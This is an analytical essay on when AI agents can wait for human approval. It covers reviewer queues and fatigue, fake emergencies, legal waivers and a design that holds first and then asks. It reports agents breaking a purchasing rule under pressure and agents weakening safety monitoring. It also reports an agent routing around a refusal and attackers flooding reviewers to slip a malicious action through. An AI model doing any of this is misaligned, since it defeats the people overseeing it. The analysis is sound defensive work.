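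Semperis' *Ransomware Holiday Risk Report* (2025) surveyed 1,500 people in IT and security, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Of those who reported a ransomware attack, 52% said it came on a weekend or holiday, days that make up roughly 31% of the year. By contrast, Sophos found ransomware spread almost evenly over the week, with a slight rise on Thursdays and Fridays, which would put only about 29% of it on weekends. Sophos used case records and Semperis used questionnaire answers, so attackers' preference for nights is better supported than their preference for weekends. Both companies sell security products and benefit if customers worry about attacks while they are away.

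Semperis's staffing figures are probably more reliable, because respondents should know their own rotas. Among organisations with a security operations centre (the team that monitors for attacks), 78% cut its staff by at least half on weekends and holidays, and 6% left it unstaffed. The most common reason was to give employees a better work-life balance, and 29% said they hadn't expected an attack. If alerts keep arriving at the same rate, halving the staff will more than double the approval delay.

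### What happens when requests queue up

A reviewer who spends an average of three minutes on each request can handle 20 an hour. If only 15 arrive each hour, a queue still forms at times, because requests arrive at random moments and some take longer to judge than others. In the standard model of such a queue, the mean time from request to answer is one hour divided by the spare capacity in requests per hour. Here the spare capacity is 20 − 15 = 5, so an answer takes 12 minutes on average, nine of them spent waiting in the queue.

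If a rival can cause four more requests an hour, a 27% increase, the spare capacity falls to one request an hour and the mean approval delay becomes five times as long, at 60 minutes. Against an intruder who takes ten minutes on average, as in the earlier examples, the chance that the answer arrives first drops from 45% to 14%. At 20 requests an hour or more, the backlog keeps growing until the rate falls.

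A single burst of false alarms also causes lasting delays. If fifty arrive together, a real request just behind them waits about two and a half hours. Because ordinary requests keep coming in, a reviewer who can handle only five extra requests an hour needs about ten hours to clear the backlog.

Reviewers under this pressure may work faster. At 19 requests an hour, spending two and a half minutes on each instead of three would cut the delay from 60 minutes to 12. The queue then looks normal again, and the harm appears only when a hurried reviewer misses something.

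The agent can also ask less often. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies a language model that can answer a question itself or pass it to human experts, who have a queue. The paper proves that the model should defer only when the expected cost of its own mistake exceeds the cost of a review, including the wait. Suppose a mistake costs 100, a review costs 5 and takes 3 minutes, and each minute of delay costs 1. With nobody in the queue, asking costs 8, so the model should ask whenever its chance of being wrong is above 8%. With 20 requests ahead, asking costs 68 and the threshold rises to 68%. The full rule also counts the delay that each new request causes for later ones.

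Saketos and colleagues tested a learning version of this rule on mathematical and medical questions. Accounting for the queue made no difference when experts finished each review before the next question arrived, but it made a large difference when they fell behind. The theory assumes that experts are always right and that questions arrive at random, with nobody choosing when to send them.

Under a rule like this, the longer the backlog, the more doubtful the actions an agent will take by itself, which gives a rival another reason to fill the queue. In the model of Saketos and colleagues, the queue has a maximum length, and the system can't defer at all once it is full. A rival that wants an agent to act without a human check may therefore only need to keep the human busy.

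### A simulated reviewer who gets tired

These calculations assume that the reviewer gives the last request of the day as much attention as the first. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a reviewer who tires. The simulation uses 125 actions that a programming agent might propose, most of them chosen to be hard to judge. Turan labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block. Simple rules or a language model gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100, and actions above a chosen threshold went to the reviewer.

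The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a certain number of reviews. After that, the chance of catching one falls by two percentage points with each further review until it reaches 20%. Sending more actions for review means the agent takes fewer dangerous ones unchecked, but it also tires the reviewer.

| Reviews before fatigue begins | Safest share of actions to send | Dangerous actions let through at that setting | Dangerous actions let through if the agent sends everything |
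|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan then hid one malicious action behind a stream of harmless ones. The simulated reviewer could handle 25 reviews before tiring. When the system sent 88% of routine actions for review, 50 harmless actions gave the malicious one a 40% chance of approval, and longer streams raised this to about 80%. When the system sent only 26%, the attack failed every time until the stream reached about 100 actions. By 250 actions, the chance of approval was again about 80%, so selective review delayed the attack but didn't prevent it.

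These results follow from an assumed fatigue curve, as Turan acknowledges, and the simulated reviewer never recovers. The flooding test also assumes that the malicious action looks risky enough to reach the reviewer. Asking less often keeps the reviewer fresh, but an attacker who can make a harmful action look routine will bypass the reviewer. People may also disagree about what is risky. When Turan had a language model label the actions while playing three different reviewers, the "pragmatic" one called 87 of them safe and the "cautious" one called 45 safe.

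### How often do people approve bad requests?

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This rate alone doesn't show that they are careless, because most requests are harmless and a perfect reviewer might approve nearly as many. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them, so they don't approve everything by reflex.

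A better test is to plant a dangerous request and count how many people refuse it. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on programming tasks and, at some point in each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

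Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making the automated check the default, so it had an interest in how the comparison came out. The testers also weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose than real users. But the results suggest that Turan's simulation overestimates reviewers. The simulated reviewer starts out perfect and becomes unreliable, while the real testers missed about five in six dangerous commands before they had much reason to be tired. A rival facing reviewers like these would gain little from tiring them first.

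Reviewers were more careful in two other experiments. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, 2026) gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of which broke the user's instructions. In one, the agent asks to send a file to an approved auditor, but it built the file from raw data the user had told it not to share. Yan (*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 2026) had people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for.

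| Experiment | Bad requests shown | Bad requests approved |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, programming testers | One per session | 86% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | Six out of 12 | 55% |
| Hossain and colleagues, best display | Six out of 12 | 24% |
| Yan, asked about every action | Seven out of 18 | 40% |

People approved the largest share of bad requests in the experiment where those requests were rarest. The experiments differ in many other ways, so this might be a coincidence. But if rarity makes people less watchful, reviewers in real organisations may do worse than these volunteers, because most of the requests they see are fine. A rival that floods them with harmless requests would make the bad ones rarer still.

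Some of the approvals in Yan's experiment were arguably reasonable. Thirty of the 34 people who were asked about every action let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, a call nobody had requested but few would mind. Only seven let it post publicly that the user was travelling.

Yan's results also suggest that fatigue isn't the whole explanation. Another group first set their own rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting things, and chose "ask me" for 81% of those rules. They then received about 11 requests instead of 18, yet approved 67% of the out-of-scope actions they were asked about. This comparison is imperfect, because people who had banned a kind of action never saw requests for it. But the group with rules also blocked fewer out-of-scope actions overall.

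Careful review also takes longer. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, the display that reduced unsafe approvals to 24% raised the median decision time from 16 seconds to 33. If reviews took twice as long in the queue described above, the reviewer could handle only ten requests an hour while 15 arrived. An organisation that asks its reviewers to be more careful, without cutting requests or adding staff, may make them easier to overload.

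Some users stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do. Interviews with software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also indicate that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or haste rather than growing trust. One interviewee refused several requests, but the agent continued by another route. An agent that responds to each refusal by trying another route can overload its own reviewer even when no rival is involved.

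Criminals already exploit people's habit of approving login requests. In a case that Sophos describes, employees typed their passwords into a fake login page, and the attacker immediately used them on the real site. This triggered a genuine request to confirm the login, which the employees approved because they were expecting one. The attack worked without a flood of requests or a tired reviewer. The company was slow to reset the stolen passwords, and almost a week later the attacker could still use one of the accounts to send more fake links. The attack reached more than a fifth of the employees before Sophos's team stopped it.

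### Emergencies that aren't real

Organisations often relax approval requirements in emergencies, when waiting does the most harm. But if claiming an emergency is enough to skip approval, anyone who wants to avoid approval has a reason to claim one.

Police requests for customer data show how an approval step can be attacked. Companies normally require a subpoena or warrant, which their legal teams may take days to process, according to TechSpot. When somebody's life is in danger, officers can instead send an emergency data request, which is meant to bypass routine verification. SecurityWeek reports that the hacking group Lapsus$ and others have abused this exception. The FBI's *Easy Access to Information for Conducting Fraudulent Emergency Data Requests* (2024) warned that criminals were sending such requests from hacked government email accounts. One impostor quoted by TechSpot says a request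 took 20 minutes.

Schneier, in *Criminals Exploiting FBI Emergency Data Requests*, compares the exception to a deliberate weakness in encryption. If police have a way around a protection, criminals will use it too. Some of the fake requests cited made-up cases of human trafficking, and one claimed that a person would "suffer greatly or die" unless the company handed over the data. Employees find it harder to insist on checking a request when the harm it describes is worse.

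Companies can't easily abolish the exception, because some of the emergencies are real and a person could die while lawyers examine the paperwork. Whether the exception does more good than harm depends on how many claims are false. If acting on a true claim gains 10 and acting on a false one loses 100, as in the earlier model, acting without a check loses on average once more than one claim in eleven is false. If acting on a true claim gains 50, the limit is one in three. The share of false claims is likely to rise after the exception becomes known, since each successful fake encourages others to try. SecurityWeek reported that the FBI had seen a spike in posts about the process on criminal forums.

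An AI agent may make an exception for emergencies even if nobody has written one. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested twelve language models as purchasing assistants for a company. An environmental rule in their instructions required large purchases to come from certified suppliers, who cost nearly twice as much as the others. The models often broke the rule when an employee pressured them, for example by mentioning a deadline or a tight budget, or by claiming the authority to make an exception. The certified suppliers took seven or eight days to deliver and the others two or three, so a deadline also gave the models a practical reason to ignore the rule.

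The models mentioned the rule in their stated reasoning in 96% of more than 6,000 violations, so they hadn't overlooked it. Most of the twelve models had openly available weights, and stronger models may behave differently. The rule was about suppliers, but an instruction to get a person's approval could fail in the same way if it exists only in the agent's prompt and no separate control blocks the action.

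Agents also seem to judge urgency more by what they are told than by the time they have left. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026), language models negotiating with each other against a clock closed more deals when every turn came with a reminder that the deadline was approaching than when they saw a countdown. Those reminders were true, but a rival could send the same words when hours remain, and an agent that doesn't check them against a clock might decide it can't wait for its human.

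## When do existing rules let a machine act without asking?

People have faked police requests to exploit rules that let anyone claiming an emergency skip a check. Rules in some fields still let machines act without approval, or let a machine's instruction replace it, because a person would often answer too late. These rules, called waivers here, differ in who grants the permission, what triggers it, what it covers and who is responsible for the result.

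### Trading: limits on every order, approval of none

American and European rules let trading software send orders that nobody has looked at. In the United States, SEC Rule 15c3-5 (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011) requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to have controls "reasonably designed to manage the financial, regulatory, and other risks" of that access. The controls must block orders that would exceed "pre-set credit or capital thresholds" and reject those whose price or size suggests a mistake. SEC staff say these requirements apply to all orders, whether a trader types them or a computer generates them.

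The broker is responsible for the controls. *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), the Federal Register notice adopting the rule, places them under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", with limited exceptions, so a customer in a hurry can't loosen them. Surveillance staff must receive reports immediately after each trade, and the broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply. The rule doesn't mention a kill switch, but FINRA, the American brokers' self-regulatory body, asks highly automated firms in its *Market Access Rule* guidance whether they use such controls.

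The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires firms that use trading algorithms to have a kill switch that can withdraw some or all of their orders that haven't yet traded, "immediately, as an emergency measure". Someone chosen by senior management must authorise each algorithm before the firm uses it. Alerts must appear within five seconds of the event that causes them. The firm must also test whether staff with enough authority can reach each other in an emergency, including outside trading hours.

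The European regulation also requires a trading system to switch itself off after a set number of repeated executions and stay off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. If the controls block an order that the firm still wants to send, the software can't override them, however urgent the trade. A designated person can authorise that one trade in exceptional circumstances, and the risk management staff must verify it.

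These rules only work if firms follow them. The American rule had been in force for over a year when Knight Capital's software traded far past the firm's own position limit.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's 2024 AI Act covers human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help keep an electricity supply safe. The maker must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, and the organisation using it must assign competent people to do so. Those people must be able to "disregard, override or reverse the output" and to halt the system with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". The oversight measures must be proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting.

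For most systems this amounts to a human on the loop. The main exception is software that identifies people remotely, for instance by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two qualified people have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for police, border and asylum work if they consider it disproportionate.

Article 14 has no exception for urgency, but most systems don't need one because the article doesn't require them to wait for approval. Where it requires two people to confirm a match, that requirement applies even when time is short.

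Another part of the act does allow for urgency. Police who want to scan faces in public places in real time normally need permission from a court or an independent authority first. In "a duly justified situation of urgency" they can start without it, but they must request it within 24 hours. If the request is refused, they must stop at once and delete the data and results. A police officer claims urgency, and someone outside the police then checks the claim. A false claim is therefore less rewarding than a fake emergency data request, where the impostor keeps the data, although deleting a face match doesn't undo an arrest already made.

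Article 14 isn't yet binding. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, has until 2 August 2028. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists human oversight among the postponed duties. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the delay applies to sections 1 to 3 of the act's third chapter. The rule on face scanning is in the second chapter, so the delay doesn't affect it.

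Many agents that face fast rivals will remain outside Article 14 even after 2027. The act doesn't apply to military systems. It classes safety components of critical infrastructure as high-risk, but its preamble excludes tools used solely for cybersecurity from that category. Article 14 would probably not cover an agent that isolates a company's payment server.

### Weapons that defend against sudden attacks

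The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, sets out American policy on autonomous weapons. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a human in the decision cycle, though people often take it to mean that a person must approve every shot. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* quotes a colonel working on defence against drones who wrongly believed in 2021 that the version then in force required a human in the decision cycle.

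The directive instead requires people to approve the weapon. Three senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development begins, and again before troops receive them. The directive waives this review for weapons that "select and engage materiel targets for local defense" against "time-critical or saturation attacks". A saturation attack uses so many missiles or drones at once that defenders can't respond to them one by one.

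This waiver covers only weapons that an operator supervises and that target objects, such as incoming missiles, to defend either a base with people in it or a ship, vehicle or aircraft with people on board. A separate exemption covers the defence of remotely piloted and autonomous craft. Officials must document why a weapon qualifies, and it must still go through testing and the ordinary approval process for new equipment. The waiver saves time in procurement but not in battle, because a weapon that has passed senior review may also fire without asking.

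Some of the directive's other requirements matter more in battle. Testing must give confidence that weapons will work against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures", which should include attempts to fool them. If a weapon can't complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must break off or consult the operator, so running out of time never gives it permission to fire.

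Those who authorise, direct or operate an autonomous weapon must do so with care and in accordance with the law of war. War on the Rocks, a defence publication, argues that people exercise their judgement mainly by authorising force before a weapon is deployed, and that talk of a "loop" implies constant supervision that even conventional weapons don't have. But circumstances can change after someone gives permission. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes a hypothetical drone swarm sent to attack a particular tank formation that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the drones may hunt the tanks individually, or whether the commander would be responsible for an unlawful strike if they did.

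The policy is being revised. A January 2026 Pentagon memo on adopting AI "apparently removed" the requirement for human judgment, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026). The directive still seems to be in force, because in June the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days and review it every year. Just Security described the update as still pending in late July, so the wording quoted above is from 2023. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a bill in Congress that would define "appropriate levels of human judgment" and require human supervision of weapons, a way to intervene or stop them, and records of how they selected targets.

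Directive 3000.09 excludes cyber capabilities, so it provides no rule for a military agent that isolates a server. Such an agent may have as little time to consult a human as the weapon systems the directive covers.

### The Patriot strikes of 2003

Patriot is an American air defence system that tracks incoming objects and classifies them by how they fly. It can fire automatically or leave the decision to its crew. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, nine years before the first version of the directive, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

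The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 23 March. Patriot classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The aircraft didn't respond to the battery's electronic request to identify itself, probably because its equipment had failed. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. They believed they were under attack and fired, killing both men on board the aircraft. On 2 April another Patriot unit mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile and killed its pilot.

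A British inquiry into the loss of the Tornado found several causes. The Patriot software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered missiles from all over the world, when they could have been limited to the threat from Iraq. The battery's own communications equipment hadn't arrived, so its crew had a poor picture of what else was in the air. Their training had also taught them to react quickly and trust the system. Holding fire would have helped even if the crew had consulted nobody, because Patriot would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

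Patriot's designers had prepared for heavy missile attacks, but Iraq fired few missiles and many friendly aircraft were in the air. A Pentagon advisory panel later counted nine engagements with ballistic missiles amid about 41,000 allied flights. Suppose the system recognised all nine missiles but also mistook one flight in 10,000 for a missile. It would raise about four false alarms, and only 69% of its warnings would be right. With 200 enemy missiles and the same number of flights, 98% would be right. Allowing the same software to fire without further checks could therefore make sense in one war and be reckless in another.

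A rule that limits a weapon to materiel targets wouldn't have saved these airmen, because the system had labelled their aircraft as missiles. Having people decide whether to fire on the Tornado didn't help either, since they had little information beyond that label. An enemy might also cause such mistakes on purpose. In June 2026 Senator Gallego's office published questions to the Pentagon about the revised directive, including how it would prevent friendly fire. The questions also covered whether the Pentagon had assessed the risk of adversaries causing or exploiting incidents with autonomous weapons to turn allies against hosting American forces.

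### When a cockpit warning overrides the controller

Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS, which exchanges signals with nearby aircraft and calculates how soon they will come closest. If a collision seems possible within roughly 15 to 35 seconds, TCAS issues a resolution advisory, which is an instruction to the pilots to climb or descend. When both aircraft have TCAS, their systems coordinate so that one aircraft climbs and the other descends.

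Pilots normally need an air traffic controller's permission to change altitude. American regulations let them depart from their clearance in response to "a traffic alert and collision avoidance system resolution advisory", and require them to tell the controller as soon as possible. International procedures now require pilots to follow the advisory even if it contradicts the controller, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Once a pilot reports an advisory, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports that the conflict is over. During the manoeuvre, the controller is not responsible for keeping that aircraft apart from other aircraft affected by the manoeuvre.

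A pilot still usually flies the manoeuvre, so TCAS removes the need for the controller's approval but not all human judgement. The rule is clear about whose instruction the pilot must follow, but it became this clear only after an accident.

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo plane were approaching each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. The controller in Zurich was working alone at two workstations, and maintenance had put some of the equipment out of use. German investigators reconstructed the last minute:

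| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of nearby traffic |
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 29 | The controller, unaware of the TCAS instructions, again tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports that it is descending because of TCAS |
| 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster |
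| 0 | The aircraft collide at about 34,900 feet |

The Tupolev's co-pilot pointed out that TCAS was telling them to climb. The commander replied that the controller was guiding them down. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS, and all 71 people on the two aircraft died.

The aircraft would probably have missed each other if both crews had followed the same authority. If both had obeyed TCAS, the Tupolev would have climbed as the Boeing descended. If both had relied only on the controller, the Boeing would have stayed about 1,100 feet above the point where they collided, because the controller hadn't told it to change height. The crews had instructions from two sources and the rules didn't settle which one to follow, so the accident isn't simple evidence that machines should overrule people.

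The investigators found the rules on TCAS "incomplete and partially contradictory". The Tupolev's manual described looking out of the window and obeying the controller as the most important safeguards. Seventeen months before the Überlingen collision, two Japan Airlines jets had nearly collided after one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS. International procedures gave TCAS clear priority only in 2003, after the deaths at Überlingen. In 2007 a Swiss court convicted four employees of the air traffic control company of negligent homicide.

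No rival was involved in these cases. The collision-avoidance system TCAS works well partly because both crews want to avoid a collision and neither gains from misleading the other. It can still raise false alarms. In March 2025, several airliners near Washington's Reagan airport received warnings about aircraft that weren't there, which Senator Ted Cruz later blamed on government tests of anti-drone equipment. Someone who produced such signals deliberately could make pilots leave their assigned altitude, and the controller would have to refrain from intervening.

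### Buying while the owner is away

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, is a set of technical rules for purchases by AI agents. One of Google's examples is an agent that buys concert tickets the moment they go on sale. The tickets might sell out in ten minutes, while the agent's owner is asleep or at work. The owner therefore signs an "Intent Mandate" in advance, which sets conditions such as a price limit and a time, and the agent may pay once they are met. The digital signature lets the seller and the payment company verify that the owner agreed to those conditions.

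In the protocol's original specification, a mandate could name the permitted sellers and products, require that the purchase be refundable, and set an expiry time. The owner still had to confirm the final purchase unless they had signed a mandate that let the agent skip this step. Sellers could also ask for the owner's confirmation if they weren't sure their product matched the request.

A mandate is much like a maximum bid in an auction, but it can cover things that are harder to measure than price. The specification included a plain-language description of the purchase, which the agent wrote and the owner confirmed. Suppose the owner asks for "two good seats for under $300" and the agent pays $290 for seats behind a pillar. The payment company can easily check the price, but people may disagree about whether the seats are good. The signed mandate provides evidence in such a dispute, while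 the law and the payment companies' rules determine who bears the loss.

Mandates can also reveal too much. A seller who can read the $300 limit has a reason to charge $299. The agent's speed doesn't help its owner here, because the seller exploits the limit rather than a delay.

### How the permissions compare

The table compares the main permissions, leaving out the technical conditions.

| Setting | Who grants permission | What triggers the action | What it covers | Who answers for the result |
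|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated trading | The trading firm, under the regulator's rules | The software's strategy, if the order passes the checks | Orders within limits on price, size and exposure | The firm |
| High-risk AI under Article 14 | The organisation using the system | Normal operation | The system's intended use, with a person able to stop it | The maker for the design, the user for providing oversight |
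| Urgent face scanning in the EU | The police at first, then a court or independent authority | Urgency that the police must justify | A search for a purpose listed in the act | The police |
| Defensive weapons | Commanders, once the Pentagon has approved the weapon | An attack detected by the weapon's sensors | Local defence against materiel targets | Those who authorise, direct or operate the weapon |
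| Collision avoidance | Aviation authorities | A fixed calculation of time to the closest approach | A climb or descent until the danger has passed | The pilot for the manoeuvre, with the controller relieved of separation |
| Shopping mandates | The owner | The conditions in the mandate | One purchase within the stated terms | Depends on the law and payment rules |

In most of these cases, somebody gives permission before the urgent moment. The exception is face scanning, where the police must justify their actions to an outsider afterwards. Most of the permissions are narrow, but only some, such as those for TCAS and the exempted weapons, are meant to prevent harm. Trading software and shopping agents are used for gain, and their rules instead limit the money at stake. This keeps the loss from a mistake (L in the earlier model) small enough to justify acting without approval.

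None of these rules lets a machine extend its own permission by declaring a situation urgent. But TCAS and defensive weapons rely on a machine's assessment of the danger. That assessment is a fixed calculation, so engineers can test it beforehand, and rivals can't get an exception by arguing for one, as employees did when they persuaded the purchasing agents to ignore the environmental rule. The calculation can still be wrong, as it was about the Tornado, and a rival who knows the formula can try to feed it false signals.

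Agents built on language models can also misread what they are permitted to do. In October 2026 ABC News reported OpenAI's disclosure that agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, which nobody had intended. A trading limit leaves less room for this kind of mistake because a separate program blocks any order above the limit, however the trading software interprets its instructions.

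## How can an agent ask for approval without handing rivals the delay?

An agent can take a small protective step at once and ask a person before doing anything bigger. That step hinders rivals, so they gain less from the wait. Most of the work comes beforehand, when people decide which steps the agent may take alone, how often, and what happens if nobody answers.

### Will the answer arrive in time?

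An organisation first needs to compare its approval delay with the decision window. It should time the whole process, not just the first response, because an engineer can acknowledge an alert within minutes and still take hours to deal with it. It also needs to know how long approval takes on its worst nights, since a rival may wait for one. Unannounced drills, some at three in the morning, would show this.

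The agent should ask when even a slow answer would arrive in time, and rely on permission given in advance when even a quick one would be too late. A holding action is most useful in the difficult cases in between, when a quick answer would arrive in time but a slow one would not.

### Which actions can someone undo?

The next step is to sort the agent's possible actions by how easily someone could reverse them.

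| Action | Can someone undo it? | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| End one suspicious login session | Yes, the user logs in again | Act at once and report it |
| Block a server's new connections to other company computers | Yes, though some jobs will run late | Act at once and ask what to do next |
| Isolate the payment server | The connection yes, the lost sales no | Ask, unless the evidence is very strong |
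| Erase and rebuild the server | No | Always ask |
| Send a large payment to a new recipient | Often not | Keep the money and ask |

Actions could instead be sorted by estimated risk, but those estimates can be poor. In the test set Turan used, the software could catch every dangerous action only by also sending nearly all the safe ones to the reviewer. Ordinary work should be easier to sort than Turan's hard cases. Still, people can often check beforehand whether an action is reversible. For example, an engineer can try it on a spare server and time the full restoration.

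Some actions look more reversible than they are. Restarting a compromised computer takes a minute, but it wipes the memory, which may hold the only traces of what the intruder did. An action is also hard to reverse if the correction can't reach the affected machines, as happened with CrowdStrike's faulty update.

### Hold first, then ask

The agent takes the holding action as soon as it has reasonable grounds for suspicion, then sends its request. The request should describe the evidence, what the agent has already done, what it wants to do next and what will happen if nobody replies. The hold gives the engineer a few extra minutes to investigate. Reviewers may need that time, because the display that helped them most in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues also doubled the time they took.

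Holding actions exist outside security too. An agent buying a flight can reserve a refundable seat while its owner decides. An agent trying to buy an antique clock that another buyer also wants could offer the seller a small deposit to keep it until the evening. When no such step exists, the agent may have to choose between asking and acting, as in the earlier model.

If nobody answers in time, the agent should keep the hold in place and contact someone else, and it should never take the risky step by default. If it isolates the payment server after ten minutes of silence, a rival can take payments offline by raising an alarm when the engineer is likely to miss the page. If it sends a payment after the same wait, a fraudster can time a request in the same way. Dropping the hold after a fixed time is also dangerous, because an intruder can wait for it to end.

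### Limits on advance permission

Holding actions need approval in advance, because the agent takes them before anyone has looked at the case. The permission should state which actions it covers, how large they may be, how often the agent may take them and when it expires.

These limits work together. A purchasing agent that may spend up to £200 on an order could still waste any amount by placing enough orders. If it may place only five an hour, and someone checks the orders every twelve hours, it can waste at most £12,000 before a person notices. A separate program should enforce these limits, as in trading.

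A permission should have an expiry date, so that someone has to decide again whether it is still sensible. Without an expiry date, a permission can outlive its purpose, as Knight Capital's old Power Peg function did. If nobody renews it, the agent should go back to asking for approval.

The permission also needs exceptions. A security agent allowed to suspend staff accounts shouldn't be able to suspend on-call engineers' accounts. Otherwise an intruder could raise false suspicions about the engineers and trick the agent into locking out the people who would answer its requests.

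### Evidence for going further

Sometimes the agent should take the full action without asking, because a hold might not be enough. This waiver should require evidence from at least two independent sources. Suppose that out of a million logins, 1,000 are intruders. A warning sign appears in 90% of intrusions and 1% of honest logins:

- With one sign, the agent flags 900 intruders and 9,990 honest users, so about 8% of its alarms are right.
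- With two independent signs of the same quality, it flags 810 intruders and about 100 honest users, so 89% are right.

The second sign helps this much only if honest users who trigger the first are no more likely than others to trigger the second. An employee travelling abroad might log in from both an unfamiliar country and an unfamiliar network, so seeing both signs is only slightly stronger evidence than seeing one. The use of a decoy credential would be a better second sign.

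A rival may be able to fake some signs, so the organisation should consider how hard each one is to fake. Because a message claiming an emergency takes only a sentence to write, the agent should treat it as a reason to check other evidence, but never as enough to skip approval.

### Keeping reviewers available

A rival that can fill the reviewer's queue can slow any approval, as the earlier queue example showed. Limiting requests from each source helps, but a rival may control hundreds of accounts, so the agent should also combine requests that propose the same action on the same system. Fifty alarms about one server then become one question for the engineer. Requests above the limit should wait with their holds in place, even when the queue is full.

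The organisation can also reserve one reviewer for urgent or irreversible actions. A reviewer who can handle 20 requests an hour but gets only five answers in four minutes on average, however long the ordinary queue grows. The organisation must then pay a trained reviewer who is busy only a quarter of the time. A small company might share a reviewer with other companies or pay an outside firm to provide one.

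Someone should review every action that the agent took without approval, ideally the next morning. Reviewing ten holds at three minutes each would take half an hour. Looking at them together can reveal patterns that no single request shows, such as one outside address triggering most of the holds. The review also measures how often the agent was right, which the organisation needs to know before it extends or withdraws a permission.

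### One alarm, three policies

At 3:40 in the morning the security agent suspects that someone is using a stolen account on the payment server. Intruders need 29 minutes on average to reach a second computer, as in CrowdStrike's data, but a few need less than one. The engineer uses an AI summary and answers in 12 minutes. With a holding action, the night would go like this:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
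| 3:40:00 | The agent receives the alert |
| 3:40:05 | It ends the account's sessions and blocks new connections from the server to other company computers, while card payments continue |
| 3:40:10 | It pages the engineer and asks whether to isolate the server |
| 3:45 | If nobody has acknowledged the page, it contacts a second engineer |
| 3:52 | The engineer isolates the server or releases the hold |
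| 4:10 | If nobody has decided, the hold continues and the agent pages a manager |
| 9:00 | A colleague reviews what the agent did |

To compare this with asking first and with isolating the server at once, suppose that losing a second computer costs £300,000, isolating the server loses £500 of sales a minute, and the hold causes £10 of disruption a minute. Suppose also that the hold stops nine intruders in ten, that the tenth has another way into the network, and that the engineer always decides correctly. These figures are made up, and breakout times follow the earlier model.

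| Policy | Real intrusion: chance of losing a second computer before 3:52 | Real intrusion: average cost | One false alarm | Alarms provoked every 12 minutes for an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask first | 34% | £102,000 | £0 | £0 |
| Isolate at once | 0.3% | £6,900 | £6,000 | £30,000 |
| Hold and ask | 4% | £11,100 | £120 | £600 |

The costs exclude the engineer's broken sleep and the outage after 3:52, when the engineer would take a compromised server offline for cleaning under any of the policies.

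The best policy depends on what share of alarms are real. Asking first is cheapest only if fewer than about one in 750 alarms are real, and isolating at once is cheapest if more than 58% are. Between those levels, the agent should hold and ask. The single warning sign described above is right 8% of the time. At that rate, holding costs about £1,000 per alarm on average, compared with £6,100 for isolating at once and £8,400 for asking first. With two independent signs, isolating at once becomes cheaper than holding, at £6,800 against £9,900.

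A missed page makes the hold more valuable. If the first engineer doesn't respond and the second answers at 4:04, an intruder has a 56% chance of reaching another computer under the ask-first policy and a 6% chance with the hold. A rival that deliberately sets off alarms gains little from the hold and nothing from asking first, except that the alarms tire the engineer.

Even the hold may be too late to stop the fastest intruders. If the agent acts five seconds after noticing an intruder, it has to notice within 22 seconds to stop one who needs only 27.

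### Can rivals use the hold to lock people out?

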